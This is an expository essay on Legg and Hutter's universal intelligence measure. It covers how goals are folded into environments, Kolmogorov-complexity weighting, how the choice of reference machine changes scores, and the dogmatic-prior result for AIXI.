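# Folding goals into environments in universal intelligence measures

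## What does the universal intelligence measure hold fixed, and what does it vary?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent performs across every situation that a computer program can describe. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Its score is its average success over all those situations, with simpler situations counting for more. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed the measure as a definition of intelligence for machines of any kind, however unlike humans.

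The formula has symbols for the agent and the environment it interacts with, but none for a goal. The goal is part of the environment, in the rule that determines when the agent receives reward. An agent that can pursue many goals therefore earns its score in the same way as an agent that can cope with many worlds. Legg and Hutter say that they "fold" the goal into the environment, and after this step only the environment remains to be varied.

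### From a sentence to a reward signal

Legg and Hutter based their formula on an informal definition of intelligence. To write it, they collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. The ones they relied on most describe an individual who deals with surroundings not fully known in advance and succeeds at something. Because success implies a goal, they settled on the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) counts more than 70 definitions in their collection and still treats their definition as one of six leading candidates.

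The definition has three ingredients: an agent, goals and environments. "Wide range" modifies only the environments because, just before the definition, Legg and Hutter say they will use "environments" as a collective name for environments, situations, tasks and problems. A task or a problem already includes something to be achieved, so some of the folding of goals into environments happens in the prose, before any mathematics.

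The next difficulty is how an agent learns its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to that one goal, and Legg and Hutter wanted to allow for agents that can take on different ones. A person can start trying to win a card game once someone explains the rules. But a measure that relied on explanation would require a command of language that many agents lack. Legg and Hutter note that direct explanation is not very effective even with a dog or a cat.

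Legg and Hutter convey the goal to the agent through rewards, much as a trainer gives a dog treats until it works out that rolling over earns them. The agent receives an extra input, a number called the reward, that indicates how good its current situation is, and it has to collect as much reward as it can. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from such a signal.

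They call this a blend of the built-in goal and the stated one. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it is always to get reward, as the dog's is always to get treats, but it is flexible in the broad sense that the definition leaves open what causes the reward. One environment may reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. Because the environment produces the reward along with everything else the agent perceives, specifying an environment also specifies a goal. They conclude that to set an agent any test, "it is sufficient to fully define the environment".

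This is a persuasive argument for generality. A reward signal can express a very large range of goals and requires almost nothing of the agent. But the argument doesn't justify withholding an explanation from an agent that could use one. Legg and Hutter knew that their choice had a drawback. In discussing tests on animals, they warn that, with rewards, solving a task and learning what the task is "become confounded".

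### The Two Coins Game

The paper's example is a guessing game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before the coins settle whether 0, 1 or 2 will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is its action, the number of heads is its observation, and the reward is 1 or 0. The coins, the tossing and the paying out make up the environment.

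Two fair coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess 1. But if each coin lands heads with probability $p$, guessing 2 wins with probability $p^2$ and guessing 1 wins with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 2 is the better guess once $p$ exceeds two thirds. An agent that keeps count of the heads can notice the bias and switch.

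Formally, the environment is a rule $\mu$ that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far. The version of $\mu$ printed in the paper contains a slip. It assigns the whole probability of a wrong guess to each of the two ways of being wrong, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. Repairing it also brings out the two parts from which the game is made:

$$\mu(o, r \mid a) = \begin{cases} d(o) & \text{if } r = g(a, o), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

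Here $a$ is the guess, $o$ is the number of heads and $r$ is the reward. The function $d$ is the dynamics, the world without the reward. In this case it describes the coins, and for fair ones $d(0) = \tfrac14$, $d(1) = \tfrac12$ and $d(2) = \tfrac14$. The function $g$ is the goal, and equals 1 when $a = o$ and 0 otherwise. Either function can change without changing the other.

| Coins | What earns the reward | Best guess | Chance of reward in a round |
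|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | A correct guess | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fair | A wrong guess | 0 or 2 | 0.75 |
| 80% heads | A correct guess | 2 | 0.64 |
| 80% heads | A wrong guess | 0 | 0.96 |

Swapping the fair coins for biased ones changes only the world, and rewarding wrong guesses instead of correct ones changes only the goal. Legg and Hutter's framework treats the table's four entries as four environments and does not record which of them share their coins or their reward rule.

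### The formula

The agent and environment take turns, producing a history of observations, rewards and actions, $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$. The agent $\pi$ is a rule that takes the entire history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment $\mu$ takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no limit on how the agent works internally.

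A stream of rewards becomes a score only if there is some way to compare early rewards with late ones. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward $i$ steps ahead by $\gamma^i$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ an agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. But whatever horizon one picks, some task needs a longer one, and Legg and Hutter did not want a different definition of intelligence for every value of $\gamma$. They dropped discounting and required instead that the total reward an environment pays out never exceed 1. The value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is then just its expected total reward:

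$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots\,], \qquad 0 \le V_\mu^\pi \le 1.$$

The Two Coins Game as described breaks this cap, since a reward of 1 per round adds up without limit. One remedy is to give a reward of $2^{-k}$ for a correct guess in round $k$. The maximum total reward is then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \ldots = 1$, and with fair coins a player who always guesses 1 has an expected total of $\tfrac12$.

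This remedy changes the game, however, because half of all the reward is at stake in the first round and less than a thousandth of it is left after ten. An agent that needs ten rounds to detect a bias therefore gains almost nothing by detecting it. If the environment instead gave a reward of one thousandth for each correct guess over a thousand rounds, the total would still stay within the cap, and detecting the bias would be worth a great deal. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) concludes that because the measure includes every environment that stays within the cap, it in effect includes every possible preference between early and late reward. The environment therefore determines how patient the agent ought to be, as well as its world and its goal.

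Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can output one half as the probability that a fair coin lands heads, even though no program can predict the flips.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent should expect simple environments, so a test of intelligence should reward that expectation on average. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long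 string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments in a list and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number.

Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts for 1/1024 as much. Program length depends on the programming language, which the definition fixes by specifying a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

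With these pieces in place, the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect the cap. Taken as the design of an experiment, the formula holds fixed the agent, its standing task of collecting reward, the cap and the reference machine. It varies one thing, $\mu$.

The weight also treats the environment as a single object. A program for $\mu$ has to generate both the observations and the rewards, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the whole program. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment, full of connections between the agent's actions and its observations, in which the reward is always as high as possible. Every agent is optimal there, including one that does nothing, but the environment still counts as complex and gets a low weight because of structure that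 has no bearing on the goal. They accept this result, arguing that Occam's razor concerns how plausible an environment is, not how hard it is to do well in it.

No program can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system. Practical tests could at best approximate it. Legg and Hutter can still rank some agents by reasoning from its definition. An agent that acts at random scores low, and one that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the agent with the table because it fails in almost every environment other than chess.

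### The agent with the highest score

In 2000, before the measure existed, Hutter described the agent that would score highest on it, which he called AIXI. Legg explains AIXI by starting with an agent that already knows its environment. Such an agent can find its best action by working through the possible futures. For each action, it considers every perception that might follow and how probable it is, then the best action after that perception, and so on to the end.

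A general agent does not know its environment, so Hutter replaced the unknown $\mu$ with a mixture of all environments, written $\xi$, in which each has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. AIXI runs the same search through possible futures, using $\xi$ for its predictions. As its history grows, weight shifts toward the environments that predicted that history well. AIXI thus learns how the world behaves and what brings reward through the same process, with no separate store of beliefs about its goal.

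Expected reward in a mixture is the weighted sum of the expected rewards in its components, so

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V_\xi^\pi.$$

An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in the single environment $\xi$. AIXI is defined as the agent that does best in $\xi$, so it has the highest possible score. Hutter's original definition of AIXI uses discounting, however, and Legg notes that the match is exact only without discounting and in environments with capped reward. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still defines AIXI as the optimal policy in a mixture. Like the measure, AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approximate it.

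### The definition in 2026

Two recent papers still fold goals into environments. In its account of the classical agent, *Quantum AIXI* (2025) defines everything the agent receives from its environment as an observation paired with a reward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restates Legg and Hutter's proposal for readers from another field and doesn't mention goals, describing the measure as a decision maker's expected performance across environments, weighted by their likelihood.

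*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, gives the fullest restatement of the measure. It defines an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics cover how the state of the world changes, over time and in response to the agent, and how the agent perceives that state. The reward function assigns a number to each change of state and action. The report describes the score as average performance across all computable tasks, which a footnote defines as "All computable environments with all computable reward functions."

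The footnote uses "environment" for the world alone, whereas the later definition uses it for the world and the reward function together. Genewein and colleagues switch between the two usages without comment, which is fine if ranging over all pairs of worlds and goals is equivalent to ranging over all folded environments. They also use the score as a scale on which to place human-level AI, superintelligence and, at the far end, AIXI. They say that their use of it "is not literal" and that one could restrict the tasks to those of human interest. Still, a reader who takes the scale seriously will want to know what a high position on it implies.

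In reply to the objection that the real universe does not provide rewards, Legg and Hutter granted that "a more accurate framework" would have an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. They chose to fold the goal system into the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI without this folding, in which environments produce only observations and a separate utility function assigns a value to the whole history.

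Chess helps show whether it matters that the measure folds goals into environments. Legg and Hutter illustrate flexibility by pointing out that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Changing the rules changes the environment, but one could also keep the rules and change the goal, for instance by asking Kasparov to lose as quickly as possible. He could begin at once because he would understand the request. In the formula, both changes are new environments, and unless the observations included the request, he would have to work out from the rewards that the goal was now to lose.

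Some critics held that an agent unable to choose its own goals is not intelligent. Legg replied that, with machines, "we want to be the ones defining what the machine's primary objective is". That wish is about goals specifically, but the score combines goals with environments, so a high score does not show whether an agent would do something else if people asked it to. Does combining the two lose anything that matters?

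## Are goals and environments interchangeable in the mathematics?

Goals and environments are interchangeable in only one direction. Combining any computable goal with any computable world produces an environment that the measure already includes, as long as the total reward stays within the cap. But changing the goal usually can't reproduce the difference between two environments, because a new reward rule leaves the agent's other observations unchanged.

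### Building a folded environment

Start with dynamics $d$ and a goal $g$. Write $h$ for the history up to and including the agent's latest action. The dynamics give the probability $d(o \mid h)$ of each possible next observation $o$, and the goal gives the reward $g(h, o)$ that accompanies it. The folded environment is

$$\mu_{d,g}(o, r \mid h) = \begin{cases} d(o \mid h) & \text{if } r = g(h, o), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

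The world produces an observation, and the goal assigns it a reward. The Two Coins Game is the special case where nothing before the latest guess matters.

To count as an environment in the measure, the combination of $d$ and $g$ must have probabilities that add up to 1. It does, because each observation keeps the probability it had in $d$ and comes with exactly one reward. The probabilities must also be computable, and a program can compute them by running $d$ and then $g$. Finally, the total reward that $g$ assigns must not exceed 1 on any possible history.

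None of these conditions ties a particular goal to a particular world. If $\mu_{d,g}$ qualifies, and $g'$ is another computable goal that respects the cap, then $\mu_{d,g'}$ qualifies too. The class of environments is closed under swapping goals and contains every pairing of a qualifying world with a qualifying goal.

Every environment also belongs somewhere in this grid, because the rules of probability allow one to split it:

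$$\mu(o, r \mid h) = \mu(o \mid h)\; \mu(r \mid h, o).$$

The first factor produces the observation and serves as the dynamics. The second produces the reward given the observation and serves as the goal. The only generalisation this requires is that goals may give rewards at random, as a slot machine does. The two senses in which Genewein and colleagues use "environment" therefore have the same members.

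Changing only the goal is ambiguous when the world responds to past rewards. Suppose a game show displays the player's winnings on a scoreboard. If the producers change what earns money, the scoreboard could show the new winnings or keep showing what the player would have won under the old rule. Both versions are valid environments, and either could arguably count as the same world with a new goal.

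Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, had to settle this for the most basic swap of all, which reverses the sign of every reward. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that an environment can punish an agent as well as reward it. The reward-reversed twin of an environment $\mu$, written $\bar\mu$, pays $-r$ wherever the original pays $r$. Their definition reverses the past rewards as well:

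$$\bar\mu(o, r \mid h) = \mu(o, -r \mid \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the history $h$ with every reward reversed. The world therefore behaves as though nothing had changed, and the scoreboard keeps showing the old total.

An environment is well-behaved if it is computable and gives every agent an expected total reward between −1 and 1. An environment is well-behaved exactly when its twin is. The proof pairs each agent with a counterpart that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed. The agent's expected total reward in the twin is the negative of its counterpart's in the original environment, so it also lies between −1 and 1.

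Some operations on rewards, however, can break Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, invert a goal by replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$, which works in their version of the framework because they discount later rewards. Under Legg and Hutter's cap, the same replacement would turn an environment that always gives a reward of 0 into one that gives 1 at every step, and the total would grow without limit.

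### What folding costs in program length

The measure also gives each environment a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so whether goals and environments are interchangeable depends on more than membership in the class of environments. The weight of a folded environment depends on the length of the shortest program that produces both of its parts.

One such program consists of three pieces laid end to end. The first is a fixed set of instructions for combining a world with a goal. The second is the shortest program for $d$. The third is the shortest program that produces $g$ when the program for $d$ is already available, and its length is written $K(g \mid d)$. The reference machine needs no separators between the pieces, because Legg and Hutter choose a type of machine that can tell where each program ends. The shortest program for the folded environment can't be longer than this one, so

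$$K(\mu_{d,g}) \le K(d) + K(g \mid d) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the fixed instructions and depends on neither $d$ nor $g$.

Chess shows why the goal's complexity should be measured given the world. "Checkmate the opponent" is a short goal for someone who has the rules, which define legal moves and attacks on the king, but someone without them would need a description of most of the game. Adding the world's complexity, $K(d)$, to the goal's complexity measured without the rules would therefore count the rules twice.

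If we ignore $c$ and treat the bound as exact, a 10-bit world with a 4-bit goal makes a 14-bit environment, which has a weight of $2^{-14}$, or 1/16,384. A simpler 4-bit world with a more complex 10-bit goal has the same weight, so equal success in either environment adds the same amount to an agent's score.

The same arithmetic limits how much each kind of breadth can add to an agent's score. Goal breadth is the range of goals an agent can achieve in a given world. All the possible goals in a 10-bit world share a total weight of at most $2^{-10}$, or 1/1,024, so mastering all of them would add at most that much. Environment breadth is the range of worlds in which an agent can achieve a given goal. Similarly, mastering a 4-bit goal in every world would add at most $2^{-4}$, or 1/16.

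The bound is only an upper limit, and an environment can be simpler than its parts suggest. A goal might specify at great length what reward to give if a coin lands on its edge. In a world where coins never land on their edge, that part of the goal has no effect on the environment, and the shortest program for the environment leaves it out.

A folded environment also can't be much simpler than the world it contains, because adding an instruction to leave out the rewards turns a program for the environment into a program for the world. A complicated world therefore gets little weight whatever goal is folded into it. This is why Legg and Hutter's intricate environment gets so little weight even though it gives the maximum reward regardless of what the agent does.

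### Why the constants matter

Statements about Kolmogorov complexity usually hold "up to a constant", and theorists often ignore the constant. For a weighted average it can decide the result. Take two agents and two tasks:

| Agent | Result on task 1 | Result on task 2 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.3125 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

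A ranks above B with equal weights but well below B with the other weights. The equal weights correspond to complexities of 2 bits for each task, and the other weights to 1 bit and 3 bits. Each task's complexity changes by only one bit, and a constant in a theorem about complexity can easily be larger than that.

Changing the reference machine can shift complexities in this way. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads an interpreter, so complexities measured on the two machines differ by at most the length of an interpreter. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small "for reasonable universal Turing machines". Genewein and colleagues note that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but add that in practice it "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance".

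Their caution seems right for this measure. A fixed overhead of 100 bits matters little when comparing objects whose programs are millions of bits long. But the measure is most sensitive to environments with very short programs, where 100 bits can be most of the program.

Even reversing a goal may change an environment's complexity. Adding an instruction that flips the sign of every reward turns the original environment's program into a program for the reversed one, so the two complexities are close.

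Alexander and Hutter wanted an environment and its reward-reversed twin to have equal weight, so they built a reference machine on which every program begins with one of two keywords, POS or NEG. The machine runs the rest of the program as usual after POS, and produces the reward-reversed twin after NEG. Each program has a partner of the same length, so an environment and its twin always have the same weight. They show that one can modify any suitable machine in this way. But the equality depends on someone choosing to make this modification, just as someone could rig the machine to favour a particular kind of agent.

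Swapping one goal for another never takes an environment out of the class, but it can change the environment's weight. How much each goal counts in the formula therefore depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Two rooms that look the same

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from an environment alone which row and column of the grid of worlds and goals it came from.

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button A takes it to the left room and button B takes it to the right room. The goal is to reach the left room, which earns a reward of 1. If A instead leads to the right room and B to the left, and the goal becomes reaching the right room, both the world and the goal have changed, but pressing A still earns the reward.

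Whether the agent could notice any difference depends on what it sees in the rooms:

| World and goal | Identical rooms: press A | Identical rooms: press B | Labelled rooms: press A | Labelled rooms: press B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring, reach the left room | "room", reward 1 | "room", reward 0 | "left", reward 1 | "right", reward 0 |
| Swapped wiring, reach the right room | "room", reward 1 | "room", reward 0 | "right", reward 1 | "left", reward 0 |

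If the rooms look identical, the two rows agree in every entry and so describe one environment. Labelling each room makes the observations differ, so the rows then describe two environments.

An environment $\mu$ in Legg and Hutter's sense is only a rule that links the visible history to the next observation and reward. It does not record where the agent actually is, so any two hidden arrangements that produce the same observations and rewards are the same $\mu$.

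The probability formula for splitting an environment still works here, but it recovers neither of the original goals. When the rooms look identical, it yields a world in which the agent always sees "room" and a goal that rewards pressing A. This correctly describes everything the agent can observe, but it no longer refers to a place. If someone cared about the left room, perhaps because a person was waiting there, $\mu$ would not represent that concern.

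The example also shows that averaging over pairs of worlds and goals can differ from averaging over environments. If a world's description may include hidden rooms, both rows of the table count as pairs, and the identical-room environment enters the average twice. Legg and Hutter's sum includes it once, with a weight that depends on its shortest description.

### Can worlds fold into goals?

Suppose someone fixes a single world and varies only the goal. Could the resulting environments cover everything that the measure includes?

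In general, goals and environments are not interchangeable. The construction of $\mu_{d,g}$ keeps the probability of each observation the same as in $d$ for every goal $g$. For example, changing the reward rule cannot make a fair coin land heads 80% of the time. If two environments give different observation probabilities after the same actions, changing the goal cannot turn one into the other.

The parts of a world that the agent can't see need separate treatment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. In step $k$, resting gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ and sliding gives $2^{-k}$. Climbing and then sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting for the same two steps, but an agent that considers only its next reward never finds this out by planning.

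Legg and Hutter's example gives the agent no observations apart from its rewards, so the world it sees never changes. The slide seems to be part of the world, but the probability formula places it entirely in the goal, which gives different rewards depending on the agent's past actions. A world can be folded into a goal to the extent that the agent can't observe it.

A goal could simulate another world and use the last few digits of each reward to encode what the agent would have seen there. The agent would then receive the same information through its rewards instead of its observations. This slightly distorts the rewards and helps only an agent that can work out the code. The resulting environment also differs from one in which the agent sees the other world directly.

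A more natural exception is a world, with dynamics $d_U$, that contains a programmable computer with a keyboard, a screen and a source of random numbers. For any environment $\mu$ with shortest program $p$, we can define a goal that gives no reward until the agent has typed in $p$ and started it. After that, the goal gives whatever rewards the program outputs in response to the agent's key presses.

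The goal is, in effect, "run this program and do well in it". Goals of this form bring every computable environment into a single world. Asking someone to install a new game and win it is an everyday example. But the goal language must be rich enough to express such goals. If it can express only goals such as "reach this square", the computer goes unused and the exception no longer applies.

Most of the description of a goal of this form is the program it refers to, so the goal's complexity given the world is at most $K(\mu)$ plus a constant. The computer in the world acts as an interpreter, and it adds description length much as a change of reference machine would. If the world with its computer takes 200 bits to describe, an environment's weight can fall by a factor of about $2^{200}$ when it becomes a program inside that world. The same 200 bits are added for every program, so the programs'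 relative weights stay roughly the same.

Using the computer creates other problems besides the constant. An agent that doesn't know which program to type would have to find it, and a random guess at a 14-bit program has a 1 in 16,384 chance of being right. If the agent already knows the program, it has the complete source code of the world it is about to enter. Legg and Hutter's measure is meant to test how well an agent copes with surroundings it does not know in advance, but here it would test how well the agent follows an instruction and plans in a world whose rules are available in full.

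A world with a universal computer and a sufficiently expressive goal language can reproduce the rewards of any environment, but not the agent's situation. Folding a goal into an environment does preserve that situation, because the agent faces exactly the observations and rewards that the world and the goal specify.

### The whole range as one random environment

An agent's average result over infinitely many environments equals its result in a single environment, the universal mixture $\xi$, because $\Upsilon(\pi) = V_\xi^\pi$. Leike and Hutter include this identity in their definition of the score. Their version uses discounting and a somewhat larger class of environments than the original measure, but the identity holds in both.

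In one version of the Two Coins Game, someone secretly flips a coin before play begins to decide whether correct or wrong guesses will earn the reward throughout the game. The game's two coins are fair. In the first round, every guess has a 50% chance of reward, because a guess that earns the reward under one rule doesn't earn it under the other.

After that round, the player can work out the rule from the guess, the number of heads and the reward. If the rule rewards correct guesses, the player can guess 1 and win half the time. If it rewards wrong guesses, the player can guess 0 and win three quarters of the time. Averaged over the secret flip, the chance of reward in each round from the second onward is 62.5%.

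One can describe this game either as two environments with the same coins and opposite goals or as a single environment with a hidden switch. The best way to play and the expected reward are the same in both cases. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that, at any point in the interaction, an agent's expected future reward in a mixture of environments is the weighted sum of its expected future rewards in the components. Each weight is adjusted for how well its component predicted the history so far. In the game, the first round changes the two weights from one half each to 1 and 0.

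The universal mixture works in the same way with every environment at once. Leike and Hutter give two ways to construct it: adding up weighted environments, or running random bits as a program on a universal machine. The chance that the bits begin with a particular program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$, so shorter programs are more likely. In the second construction, the random bits determine the agent's world and goal together.

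The two constructions agree up to a constant factor but need not be equal. One reason is that many different sequences of random bits can produce the same environment. For instance, both descriptions of the identical-room world would contribute to its probability.

Some random programs also stop responding partway through an interaction, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines two ways to interpret the missing probability. It can be the chance that the interaction ends, which some researchers equate with the agent's death, or it can represent complete ignorance about what happens next.

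In Leike and Hutter's version, the class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including the mixture $\xi$ itself. An agent's score in $\xi$ equals the weighted sum of its scores across the class, so an agent with the highest possible score is a specialist in $\xi$ in the same sense that Deep Blue is a specialist in chess.

An agent that succeeds in $\xi$ is not narrow in any ordinary sense, since it must cope with whatever program is drawn at random. But counting environments cannot measure its breadth, because the formula expresses the definition's "wide range of environments" as uncertainty about a single environment. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) also restates the identity, then proposes an alternative that weights goals separately and gives them to the agent as an extra input.

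The identity does not depend on Kolmogorov complexity either. *A Model-Free Universal AI* defines a mixture environment for any list of environments with positive weights. For example, a benchmark that picks one of 50 video games at random is equivalent to one video game with 50 possible opening screens.

The redescription also works in the other direction. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that one could treat a single random environment as a collection of deterministic ones, each with its own random seed. The survey does not do this by default, for the practical reason that nobody controls the seed in the real world, but the mathematics permits either choice.

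### Goals as part of the state

Researchers who train agents on many tasks use a closely related technique. The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Researchers add a context to this model, which specifies the agent's task and stays fixed during each attempt. The survey defines the state of the resulting process as the pair of the ordinary state and the context, which combines the whole collection of tasks into one process.

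Its main example is Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI that generate each level from a number called a seed, which is the context. In the standard procedure, researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels. Each game, with all its levels, counts as a single process.

A context can change the world, the goal or both. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) allows for parameters that alter the dynamics and parameters that specify a task by altering the reward. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes the context as "the task, goal and/or environment". It treats two established fields as special cases of one model: multi-goal learning, where the context changes the reward, and transferring a robot from simulation to reality, where the context changes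 the dynamics or what the robot sees. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, the mathematics does not distinguish between the goal and the world.

If the agent in this model can see the context, adding the context to the state produces an ordinary Markov decision process, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) explains. There is then no need to model the dynamics and rewards separately for each context. If the agent can't see all of the context, it has to infer the rest and track its uncertainty.

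Designers often use this freedom to treat goals and worlds differently. The survey gives the example of a self-driving car whose context includes its destination, the weather and the road surface. The car receives its destination directly, but it may have to infer some of the other information from what it observes. An agent that receives its goal as an input in this way is called goal-conditioned.

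When the context is hidden, the agent's uncertainty can become part of the state instead. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a process whose hidden state contains the identity of the current task, including both its reward function and its dynamics. If one replaces this hidden information with the agent's beliefs about it, the result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the belief as a single probability distribution over rewards and transitions together,

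$$b_t(R, T) = p(R, T \mid \tau_{:t}),$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $T$ gives the transitions between states, and $\tau_{:t}$ is the agent's experience so far. The best policy depends on the current state and on this belief.

AIXI also learns about its world and its rewards together, but it applies the same idea to every computable environment. Exact calculation is usually infeasible even for much smaller sets of tasks. According to the tutorial, such methods are tractable only in simple domains unless one makes strong approximations.

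Goal-conditioned training also has a counterpart within Legg and Hutter's class. Any environment built from a world and a goal can be modified so that its first observation describes the goal. This makes its program only slightly longer, because the program already contains the goal and just has to print it. The measure therefore includes many environments in which the agent receives a description of its goal.

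But the class is closed under swapping goals. For every environment that begins with the message "reach the left room" and rewards doing so, another begins with the same message and rewards reaching the right room. The environment with the truthful message may have a shorter program, but reversing the message can take only a short extra instruction. The designers of a goal-conditioned agent can ensure that it is rewarded for achieving the goal it receives. In the universal mixture, a stated goal is one more observation, and the agent has to learn from its rewards whether to believe it.

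## Who decides which goals count?

Every environment in Legg and Hutter's measure contains a goal, so the weights on environments are also weights on goals. Whoever chooses the reference machine sets those weights. The formula does not show how much each goal counts, and nobody has to state or defend those weights.

Legg and Hutter point out that the result of an intelligence test for people depends on which problems it contains and how much each one counts, and that those decisions reflect the designers' culture and values. They hoped to avoid such decisions by including every computable environment and weighting each by its Kolmogorov complexity, because computation is not specific to any culture or species. They admit that they "have not entirely removed the problem", because they still have to choose a reference machine.

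### Simple goals dominate

Take a single world $d$ and consider only the environments that contain it. Each goal's share of their total weight is

$$w(g \mid d) = \frac{2^{-K(\mu_{d,g})}}{\sum_{g'} 2^{-K(\mu_{d,g'})}},$$

where the sum counts goals that never differ in that world only once. These shares add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over goals.

Suppose the agent's world is a screen it can draw on. A rule that rewards a white pixel in the corner is very short, but a rule that rewards a good likeness of a particular person is long. If the portrait environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits longer, the pixel environment gets $2^{1000}$ times as much weight. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this effect in AIXI, which initially treats simpler reward functions as exponentially more likely. They call this "not an arbitrary choice" and say it follows from first principles.

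Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 can't hold for every reference machine, because some have no program shorter than 200 bits. But Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, makes a similar point that holds for all of them. The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite list of environments always accounts for all but a tiny part of the score. The reference machine determines which environments, and therefore which goals, are on that list.

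### Giving one goal half the weight

Hibbard also shows how to give any chosen environment the most weight. He modifies an ordinary reference machine so that the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment and any other program runs only with a string of zeros in front of it. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and a long enough string of zeros makes the combined weight of all the others arbitrarily small.

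The Two Coins Game shows that this can amount to choosing a goal. Suppose the coins are fair, the rewards total no more than the cap, and all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. The table gives the scores of two simple players. The other environments can add at most 0.001 to each score.

| Favoured environment | Always guess 1 | Always guess 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins, correct guesses earn the reward | 0.250 | 0.125 |
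| Fair coins, wrong guesses earn the reward | 0.250 | 0.375 |

The coins are the same in both rows, but the ranking of the players reverses because someone preferred a different goal.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use the same freedom against AIXI. AIXI's initial weights also depend on a reference machine, so one can rig either the agent or the measure. In their discounted version of the framework, scores lie between 0 and 1. They call an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever "hell" and one that gives 1 forever "heaven".

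Their proofs rely on a short lemma. If you scale down all the weights in a universal mixture and give the freed weight to any one environment in the class, the result is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a weight above zero.

To build the dogmatic prior, they choose any policy $\pi$ that a program can carry out, however foolish. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to hell. They then combine the two, using a small number $\varepsilon$:

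$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

While an agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so its experience leaves their relative weights at 1 to $\varepsilon$. If it departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. As long as the expected value of $\pi$ under the original mixture is more than $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice. AIXI with this prior therefore follows $\pi$ and never tries the action that could show the threat to be empty.

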